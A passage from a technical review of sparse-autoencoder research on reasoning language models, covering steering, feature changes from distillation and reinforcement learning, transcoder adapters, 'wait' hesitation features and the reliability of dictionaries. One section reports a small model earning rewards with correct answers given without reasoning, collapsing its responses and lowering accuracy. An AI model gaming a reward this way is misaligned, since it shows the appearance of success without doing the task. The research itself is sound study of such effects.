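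The pattern has exceptions. In Qwen3-8B, Khan and colleagues found that features with close neighbors were somewhat more likely to miss the threshold, but among the features that reached it, similarity did not predict the coefficient. In Gemma 2 2B, the relationship disappeared at layer 24, close to the output, where many completions became incoherent.

Ronge and colleagues came to a similar view when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering demonstrations with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines sensitivity to context, using 300 features of Gemma 2 2B. It looks for ways to predict, before steering, how stable a feature's effect will be across 2,048 short contexts and how far it will spread to features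 four layers later.

Because successful steering depends on so many conditions, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. The model may use it at other moments or in combination with other features, or the steering may have been too weak, too strong or too early.

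## What reasoning training changes inside the model

Steering shows what a direction can do in a trained model, but not where the direction came from. Reasoning training might create a feature that the base model lacks. It might keep an existing feature and give it a new effect, such as making the model write "wait". Or it might mainly teach the model more mathematics and science, which would help it solve more problems. All three could happen in the same model.

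The changes that reasoning training makes inside a model affect how far researchers can trust a base model's dictionary, such as most of those in Qwen-Scope, on a reasoning model. The evidence so far comes only from distilled reasoning models and small ordinary models trained by reinforcement learning, not from a full reasoning model.

### Changing the model and the text separately

Galichin and colleagues looked for the origin of the 46 features that they had picked with ReasonScore and then by hand. These features come from the R1 distillation of Llama, which DeepSeek made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. A dictionary depends on the text as well as the model, so they changed the two separately. They first trained a dictionary on the base model reading ordinary text. They then continued its training in steps, each using 30% as many tokens as training from scratch. One version switched to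 reasoning traces first and to the distilled model second, and another did the reverse. At each stage, they counted how many of the 46 features had a match:

| Model | Text | Order of changes | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | None | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | Text only | 4% |
| Distilled | Ordinary | Model only | 0% |
| Distilled | Reasoning traces | Text, then model | 60% |
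| Distilled | Reasoning traces | Model, then text | 51% |

They conclude that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training. The two zeros are weak support for this, because a dictionary trained on few reasoning traces is unlikely to learn features for them. Even the distilled model scores zero on ordinary text. The comparison between 4% and 51% is more informative, because both dictionaries had one step of training on reasoning traces, but the traces went through different models. The dictionary that reached 51% also had an extra step on ordinary text, which seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

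Whether a feature counts as present depends on the cosine similarity between its direction, u, and a direction v in the other dictionary:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Galichin and colleagues count a feature as present in the other dictionary if its cosine similarity with any direction there is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold comes from earlier work on comparing dictionaries. A match is very unlikely to be luck, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

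A missing match is harder to interpret. If training rotates a base-model feature from direction (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the two is 0.6, so the feature counts as new under the rule, although it may still represent the same thing. The rule can also miss combinations of features. A direction that is the equally weighted sum of three orthogonal base-model features has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as absent from the base model even though the base dictionary can represent it exactly.

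The results give a rough idea of how often the rule misses a feature. At the last stage, the dictionary covered the same model and similar reasoning traces to those that the 46 features came from, yet 40% of these features had no match. Galichin and colleagues suspect this was because they adapted an existing dictionary instead of training a new one. Of all 200 candidates, 78% had a match, so the features that passed the manual check were matched less often than those that failed it.

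A 40% miss rate is too small to explain a drop from 60% to 4%, so these directions probably differ in some way between the two models. But the difference could be a rotation, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rotated features. It would also help to know how many random features from the same dictionary have a match in the base model. If few do, the 4% reflects a general shift in the activations more than anything about reasoning.

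### A backtracking direction from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same two models without a dictionary and found a representation that training seems to have reused. They had the distilled model generate reasoning traces for 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where the model backtracked. They then ran both models on these traces. For each model, they averaged the activations shortly before backtracking and subtracted the overall average across the traces. This gave them a steering vector from each model, which they could add to either one.

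The vectors worked best when they came from layer 10 and from positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At that point the model hasn't yet written the "wait" that marks the backtracking, so the vectors can't simply be a trace of that word.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector worked about as well as the one computed from the distilled model. Neither vector had this effect in the base model. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so both models represent something similar before a change of course, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking.

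Directly promoting words associated with backtracking doesn't explain the result. Ward and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the base model's vector directly promotes, and found no significant boost for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words, but steered less effectively. Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem also had much less effect on backtracking.

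Adding random noise to the activations was a partial exception. It made the distilled model write "wait" noticeably more often, and the text mostly stayed coherent. Perhaps the model has learned to recheck its work whenever its internal state is unusual, which would fit Goodfire's guess about how R1 recovers from steering. Ward and colleagues leave this for later work.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is present throughout the traces, including at many points where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes absent where the model does. Steering with it at low strengths has little effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several such signals. Their main measure counts only "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss a base model's response if the model reconsidered a step in other words.

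### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements don't conflict. Galichin and colleagues compared sparse features in layer 19, while Ward and colleagues used an average direction in layer 10. An SAE is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a direction that is present at almost every token, because its training favors features that are active at few tokens. The base model could therefore contain the direction Ward and colleagues used even if it doesn't appear in any SAE dictionary for that model.

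Whether a direction counts as present in both models also depends on the threshold. Ward and colleagues' direction, with a similarity of 0.74, would count as present in both under the 0.7 rule. If training had rotated it by another four degrees, it would have counted as missing from the base model, even if steering with it worked just as well.

The conclusions are harder to reconcile. Galichin and colleagues describe their features as existing only in models with reasoning capabilities, which goes too far if it means that the base model has no internal signal related to backtracking. Both results would make sense if the base model already represents something that often precedes a change of course, and training makes the model act on it, creating or moving some later features. This could be tested by applying the AIRI dictionary to the base model as it reads reasoning traces. If the 46 features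 activated on the same tokens as in the distilled model, they would not be new.

### One dictionary for both models

The crosscoder that Troitskii and colleagues trained on these two models avoids the problem of matching separate dictionaries. At each token, it takes the layer 15 activations of both models and computes one shared list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_B a_B + W_R a_R + b)

Here a_B and a_R are the activations of the base and the distilled model, W_B and W_R are learned weights, b is an offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature. The models share a feature if the lengths are similar, whereas a feature with length 2 for the distilled model and 0.1 for the base model belongs almost entirely to the distilled model.

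Troitskii and colleagues selected 100 features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" and classified them as shared by the base and distilled models or exclusive to one. Many of the features that raise the probability are shared, as are many of those that lower it. None of the features that raise it is exclusive to the base model, which is unsurprising because that model wasn't trained to write "wait" at these points. Features exclusive to the distilled model are more common among those that lower the probability. So training may have added ways to suppress "wait" as well as ways to produce it.

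They warn that this classification is imperfect. The L1 penalty discourages keeping two long directions, so a crosscoder sometimes shrinks one of them nearly to zero even though both models have the concept. Shared features then look new, so the count of new features may be too high.

They also tested four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems for which the model had used the word "wait". The model had solved 81 of them without steering. They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response lowered its quality. With three features that make "wait" less likely, accuracy was between 79% and 84%, which a test of this size can't distinguish from the unsteered result. With one that makes "wait" more likely, accuracy fell to 61%, a drop of about three standard errors. All four made responses longer, by 21% to 45% at the median. Features that make "wait" less likely can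 therefore still lengthen the reasoning, perhaps by returning the model to an earlier approach.

### Features during reinforcement learning

A distilled model learns by imitation, so comparing it with its base model can't show what reinforcement learning does. Two studies tracked features during reinforcement learning and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both used 1.5-billion-parameter models, which are much smaller than R1 and produce shorter traces.

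*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines how the difficulty of training problems affects the features. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an ordinary model specialized in mathematics, for 58 steps. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in all eight attempts, medium if in only some, and hard if in none.

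They used a temporal SAE, which is trained to keep some of its features similar from one token to the next, because a stage of reasoning usually lasts longer than a word. They trained it on layer 16 of the final model and applied it unchanged to earlier versions, so each feature kept the same number and direction across versions. They then tracked each feature's ReasonScore.

The scores of thirteen features began near zero and rose steadily. One of these features is active on the phrase that introduces a final boxed answer, another at the start of a structured solution, and a third at "we can write" before a new equation. The researchers argue that training created these features and that the base model lacks the behaviors they represent.

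The ReasonScores don't establish the researchers' claim that the features were not appreciably active early on. ReasonScore subtracts a feature's share of activity elsewhere from its share near reasoning words, so a very active feature can score near zero if it is equally common in both places. Its score would then rise if its activity merely shifted toward reasoning words. If the researchers computed the scores on text that each version of the model generated, a feature for the final-answer phrase would also become more active simply because the model used that phrase more. The researchers could test their claim directly by running every version on the same text and reporting each feature's raw activity.

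The differences between difficulty levels need similar caution. The researchers counted features that rose strongly during training on one level but not on the other two, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. They suggest that hard problems can create new reasoning features, but they could interpret only 5 of the 35, including one for drawing implications and one for introducing assumptions. They describe the other 30 as most likely statistical artifacts, and without those, hard problems produce about as many features as the other levels.

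Training on hard problems also improved the model less than training on medium ones. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 30.9% before training, 31.9% after training on hard problems and 38.1% after training on medium ones. Training on hard problems often strengthened features for words like "Therefore" and "is", which are common in any long explanation, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

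Training that rewards correct answers given without reasoning can change a model a great deal without improving its reasoning. The model sometimes earned rewards this way, including on one geometry problem that it answered correctly with no work. When the researchers trained it only on that problem, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the AMC contest test fell from 39.8% to 25.3%.

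In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much less that was new. They mostly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They trained one dictionary per layer on combined activations from the original model and all its later versions, to avoid biasing it toward the final model. They define a feature's drift as its average strength after training minus its average strength before.

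Only about ten features drifted by a large amount. Drift was greater near the output, with the largest value rising from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that grew weaker respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. This fits a general pattern in fine-tuning: *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that it mostly adjusts existing circuits, with the largest changes in the higher layers.

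Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model. They scored an answer strictly, requiring both the right result and the format used in training, or leniently, requiring only the right result:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Responses in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

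Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, although the steered model slightly outperforms the trained model on these strict scores. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of the gain is in presentation. A program can only reward an answer it can find, so format is an easy thing for a model to improve first. Completeness similarly influenced the reward labels that Nagilla and colleagues used.

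Longer training may add more. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. All their percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test was that size, the gain is just under two standard errors.

They also tested whether the trained model solves anything that the original could not. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and right afterward. They then let the original model try each problem 64 times with some randomness. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average, 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. For these problems, training made correct solutions more likely but didn't add a new ability. The result may not extend to AIME, because these are grade-school problems that the original model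 could already solve about a quarter of the time.

Du and colleagues found evidence that formatting doesn't fully explain the gains. Removing a small group of arithmetic features substantially lowers accuracy, while removing formatting features or random ones has almost no effect. However, adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovers only a small part of the gain. The model's calculations depend on these features, but shifting activations by a constant amount along their directions doesn't perform the calculations.

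Neither study can settle what happened in R1, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for far longer and on a model with hundreds of times as many parameters. The results from small models support the idea that reinforcement learning first strengthens what already earns rewards, but they provide little evidence about what long training can build.

### Modeling only the difference

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary that describes only what reasoning training changed. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A normal dictionary describes everything in a model's activations, most of which has nothing to do with reasoning training.

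Their method concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). They take the base model's MLP and add a small network, the adapter, that supplies what is missing:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

T(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

x is the input to the MLP, and "target" means the distilled model. The adapter T has the same form as an SAE, but it produces a correction to the base MLP's output instead of a copy of x. If the base MLP returns (2, 1) and the distilled model's MLP returns (2, 3), the adapter has to produce (0, 2). When the two outputs agree, all the adapter's features can stay inactive.

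Hu and colleagues gave each of the 28 layers an adapter with 8,192 features, about 229,000 in total. They inserted the adapters into a model with the base model's MLPs and everything else, including attention, from the distilled model. They trained only the adapters, using 50,000 reasoning traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They trained them to match the distilled model's activations and next-token probabilities, with an L1 penalty to keep the features sparse. Another loss term penalizes disagreement between predictions when activations from one model are passed into the later layers of the other. This discourages errors in one adapter that a later adapter has to correct.

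The change turns out to be much easier to describe than the full computation. The adapters work with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries of the full computation. To test them, Hu and colleagues measured how often a model's most likely next token differs from the distilled model's:

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
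| Base model | 39.2% |
| Distilled model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs fully retrained | 8.5% |

With adapters, the model also writes full reasoning traces about as long as the distilled model's. On AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, it typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy the distilled model gained over its base. Retraining the MLPs directly leaves a similar gap, so the difference in training traces, rather than the sparse features, probably accounts for much of it. The adapters make the model less stable. In the version Hu and colleagues studied most closely, 8.3% of responses degenerated into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the distilled model.

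The hybrid model, which has the distilled model's attention but the base model's MLPs and no adapters, shows little sign of reasoning. Its responses average about 1,200 tokens, and it solves 5% of the AIME 2025 problems. The changes in attention are therefore not enough to produce reasoning on their own. They may still be necessary, because every version with adapters keeps the distilled model's attention. Combining the base model's attention with the distilled model's MLPs would test that.

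### Reasoning features or subject knowledge

Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 adapter features, using passages where each feature was most active and the tokens it promoted:

| Class | Share of features | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| General language | about 48% | Punctuation, common words |
| Technical | about 37% | Mathematics, science, code |
| Reasoning-specific | 8.6% | Doubt, self-correction, rechecking |

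The rest had no clear pattern. Some of the reasoning-specific features promote words like "Wait", some respond to a particular word, and some respond to a stage of reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. For comparison, GPT-5-mini classified individual MLP neurons and put about 3% in the reasoning class for both the base and distilled models. Hu and colleagues, who call the counts a rough proxy, suggest that reasoning training may work more through added subject knowledge than through special reasoning mechanisms.

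This is the best evidence for the subject-knowledge explanation, but it is fairly weak. The instructions given to GPT-5-mini define reasoning narrowly, as the distinctive self-questioning style of reasoning models. They classify "therefore" as general language and "let x be" as technical. A feature that helps the model draw a valid conclusion could easily end up in either class.

The test text consists of reasoning traces, 71% about mathematics, 21% about code and 8% about science, so many features would be most active on technical content regardless of their function. A feature that is active at an equation might store a mathematical fact or help the model carry a result into the next step. Removing the technical features and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

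Counting features also gives each one equal weight, which can be misleading. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, a small group of features accounted for more than half the length of the responses.

### What leads to a "wait"

To find out what makes the model write "Wait", Hu and colleagues examined one instance in detail. It occurred while the model was solving a problem from AIME 2025, which is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, because b is greater than 9, so it is either 28 or 56. Therefore b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

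After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters correctly states that the sum is 70. Its most likely next token is "Wait".

Hu and colleagues traced this prediction with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each earlier token and each adapter feature contributes to a later feature or to the output. The base model's own computations don't appear as separate parts, but influence can pass through them. The graph shows these main contributions:

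- Hesitation output features, which directly promote words like "Wait", contribute most.
- Template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens of the prompt, feed into the hesitation output features.
- The words of the text also feed into the hesitation output features, mostly through computations that the base model already had.
- Earlier hesitation words in the trace contribute to "Wait" directly, as if the model were continuing a pattern.

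The graph shows no meaningful contribution from the answer, 70, and no adapter feature that checks the result or represents uncertainty about it. Hu and colleagues found similar graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of a trace and for one that followed a typo in the prompt. The answer 70 was right, and the "Wait" after it seems to come from a general tendency to hesitate at such points, although a reader would naturally take it as a sign that the model has noticed a possible mistake.

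The missing verification feature is informative, but the graph includes only new features in the MLPs, so a check that relies on changed attention would not appear as a feature. Methods of this kind also usually treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they can miss effects that work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. Finally, the graphs explain only why the model writes "Wait", and the model may do a real check after writing it.

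The graph fits Ward and colleagues' finding that backtracking relies on representations the base model already had. The hesitation output features depend on very few other adapter features, so most of their input comes from the base model's existing computations. The link from that input to "Wait" is new, and it may also depend on representations that training has altered. Hu and colleagues found that the adapter features were active at the expected places less often when computed from the base model's activations than from the distilled model's.

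### Removing the hesitation features

Hu and colleagues identified both groups of features across all layers, because a few graphs can't show that they control hesitation in general. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, which gave 4,812 features. They counted it as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest examples were at the same position in the prompt format, which gave 811. Together, the 5,623 features make up about 2.4% of the total.

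They then removed the groups from the adapters, or added them to the hybrid model, which hardly ever hesitates:

| Model | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 8.2 |

As expected, removing features chosen for promoting "wait" reduces the use of that word. The additions are more interesting because adding both groups together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The template features may mark the text as a reasoning trace and so make hesitation more likely throughout it. The number of features alone can't explain the effect, since adding or removing even 50,000 random features changed less.

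Removing both groups also cut response length by more than half on the benchmarks. On AMC 2023, the average fell from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME problems ten times, so the drop is less likely to be noise than a similar drop in a single run. Much of the hesitation seems unnecessary on the easier tests, but some of it probably helps on the hardest one.

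Hu and colleagues also added the same features, with their effects reversed, to the distilled model itself. They used half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. Responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than it had in the model with adapters.

These losses are much smaller than the 33-point loss on AIME 2024 that Galichin and colleagues found when they banned ten reasoning words. The models and tests differ, as do the interventions. The ban covered a wider range of words and blocked the model from using them even when its computation strongly favored them. Removing the hesitation features takes away much of the added push toward "wait", but the model can still write the word when the rest of its computation favors it.

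## Why the account stays partial

Even the best-supported results on reasoning features leave much of the model unexplained. An account based on features can be partial in three ways:

- Activations: the features don't add up to the whole activation, so some of what the model represents at that point is missing.
- Mechanisms: the features describe certain places in the model, such as the output of one layer, while much of the computation happens elsewhere.
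- Behavior: the features don't account for what the model does, such as when it backtracks or how it reaches a correct answer.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Ward and colleagues made a distilled reasoning model backtrack by adding a single direction to its activations, although one direction describes very little of an activation. Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters reproduce most of the distilled model's predictions, but they have no features for attention.

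### What the reconstruction misses

The AIRI dictionary explains 68.5% of the variance. The remaining 31.5% could be noise, or it could include something the model relies on. We can't tell which from the percentage, because it measures only how much variance is left unexplained.

Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first number represents the subject of the text and the sign of the second determines whether the model continues (positive) or goes back (negative). A dictionary with features only for the first number reconstructs this activation as (10, 0), which keeps 10²/(10² + 1²), or 99%, of the squared length. But it also reconstructs (10, −1) as (10, 0), so the reconstruction doesn't show whether the model will continue or go back.

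The variance explained is also 99% if the first number is 10 on half of the tokens and −10 on the other half, independently of the second. If the first number were 10 on every token, the dictionary would explain none of the variance, because variance only counts differences from the average activation. The measure would then reveal the problem.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the leftover error in ordinary Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict the error, x − x̂, by multiplying the activation x by a fixed matrix and adding an offset. This linear prediction captured about half of the error, but the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Linear prediction worked better for the error's size, capturing 70% to 95% of the variation.

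In the (10, 1) example, the error's first number is always zero and its second number always equals the activation's second number, so a linear function of the activation predicts the error perfectly. We would expect predictable error when a dictionary lacks features for whole directions. The miniature dictionary from earlier has a different kind of error. It reconstructs three of its four activations exactly and misses only (4, 3). No linear rule fits all four errors, because the miss comes from using one feature where an exact reconstruction requires two.

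Larger dictionaries mainly reduce the linear part of the reconstruction error. In the middle layers, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens. The nonlinear part worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Using the output of earlier layers' dictionaries reduced it more than choosing the active features more carefully did.

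More recent work shows that a dictionary can miss many features despite a good score. Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each correctly set to 3,200 features with 20 active at a time.

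When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9%. The other three found almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance.

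The AIRI dictionary could therefore reach 68.5% and still have missed most of the model's features, especially rare ones such as a change of method that occurs once in a long trace. However, it uses an older design that this experiment didn't include. The experiment's artificial directions also occurred independently of each other, whereas features in a real model often occur together.

### One layer, one token

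The AIRI dictionary describes the output of layer 19 in a 32-layer model. If a feature for the number 70 is active there, the number is present in some form, but the model may have calculated it in earlier layers or copied it from a previous line. The model copies through attention, and a residual-stream dictionary has no features for which tokens the model attended to or why.

Position in the text is another limit. Galichin and colleagues trained and evaluated the AIRI dictionary on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while the model's AIME traces average 12,400. More than 90% of an average trace therefore lies beyond the positions covered in training. The dictionary may work equally well there, which would be easy to check by measuring variance explained at different positions.

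The trace is also part of the mechanism. A model can write down a partial result and read it again much later, and no single activation contains that whole process. The step-level dictionaries from Zhang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues use longer units, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs that average over a whole conversation turn. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary. Even with these longer units, the features only describe what is present during a step or turn, not how one step leads to the next.

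Features that carry out an operation may also be hard to recognize by their effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. They used three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which is not a reasoning model. Some features were associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, and others with operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a string of words and copying the word that followed it.

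Few features had the same effect everywhere. The effects of fact features often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions. The effects of operation features were mostly scattered, which makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word promotes a different word in each prompt.

Many steps in a reasoning trace are operations of this kind, such as applying a rule or carrying a result forward. Fang and colleagues select features by the words those features promote, which would tend to miss such operations. Hoang and colleagues found far fewer operation features than fact features, with 4 or 5 per dictionary for copying compared with 2,828 to 12,900 for cities and countries. But they selected the two groups by different methods, so the counts don't show that operation features are rare.

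### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Feature lists are harder to trust because they differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features from a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. SAEs with an L1 penalty, like the AIRI dictionary, were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

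The mathematics of dictionary learning helps explain why the account stays partial. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, and that only strong assumptions guarantee a unique answer. One such assumption is that the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2m. In that case, no activation has two different exact descriptions with m or fewer features.

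In the miniature dictionary, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), so the spark is 3. Exact descriptions with at most m active features are guaranteed to be unique only if the spark is greater than 2m, which holds here for one active feature but not for two. For example, the activation (4, 3) equals both 4d₁ + 3d₂ and 1.75d₁ + 3.75d₃. The same guarantee for a trained TopK dictionary requires zero reconstruction error, which real dictionaries don't achieve.

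*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that most SAEs allow only positive feature strengths. If a model represents confidence and doubt as opposite ends of one direction, the dictionary needs two features for them. Such pairs use up space in the dictionary and make a unique solution harder to guarantee.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features change between runs. They trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, a small non-reasoning model from 2019. They matched features between runs using Galichin and colleagues' threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 30% Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the model and the dictionaries were smaller.

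Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and responded more to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, but this still affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones did.

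The unstable features covered roughly the same region of activation space in each run, so they weren't just noise. For example, one run could learn four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, while another learns four perpendicular directions such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match, although both sets cover the same space.

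A "reflection" feature from one run could therefore be one of several equally good ways to divide up a region related to reflection. Retraining the AIRI dictionary with several new seeds would show how many of the 46 features reappear. Good reconstruction can't replace this test. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, in some cases with limited training, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but features from different runs were barely more alike than random directions.

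### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether standard evaluations can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary, and created three baselines. The first freezes the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second does the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. The third, "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

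The table compares fully trained dictionaries with the baseline scores that Korznikov and colleagues emphasize, and with the two baselines that keep one part entirely random:

| Test | Fully trained | Emphasized baseline | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 | not given here | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
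| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained dictionaries, but it is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was orthogonal to it at the start. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features can still learn a lot. The versions with an entirely random decoder or encoder do clearly worse on reconstruction and on changing facts, and even in these, training adjusts the other half of the dictionary.

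Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. Two dictionaries can get similar scores because they are equally good or because the test is not sensitive enough to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin's audit of the widely used test set SAEBench, supports the second explanation. Chanin found two of its measures unfit for use and the others noisy and poor at distinguishing better dictionaries from worse ones.

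Readable features are also weak evidence because some of their apparent meaning can come from patterns in the text itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models.

This affects the 46 reasoning features directly, because Galichin and colleagues chose them partly by reading the passages where each was active. Five of the six people who wrote the random-baseline study also worked on the AIRI dictionary. They could apply ReasonScore and the same manual check to a partly random dictionary for the distilled model. If the partly random dictionary also produced dozens of convincing features for uncertainty and reflection, the original 46 would be much less impressive.

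### A model that solves Sudoku

Sudoku has explicit rules, so researchers can check whether a dictionary separates those rules. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on its internal state and compared each feature with facts about individual cells, such as whether a digit was given in the puzzle or repeated in its row, column or box.

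A feature counted as specific if its strongest correlation with one of these facts was more than twice its second strongest. No feature met this threshold. Feature 263, for example, had a correlation of 0.41 with a repeated digit in the box and 0.40 with another fact.

The features may fail the test because of how the model represents conflicts, rather than because of a flaw in the dictionary. Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes, which detected repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes with about 88% accuracy. The three probe directions were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The model may represent that a cell conflicts with something without separating the three rules. A wrong digit also often breaks more than one rule, which makes it hard for any feature to pass the test.

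Removing the 50 strongest features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 points, and separately removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4 points. The researchers conclude that the computation is spread across the model's state instead of concentrated in a few features.

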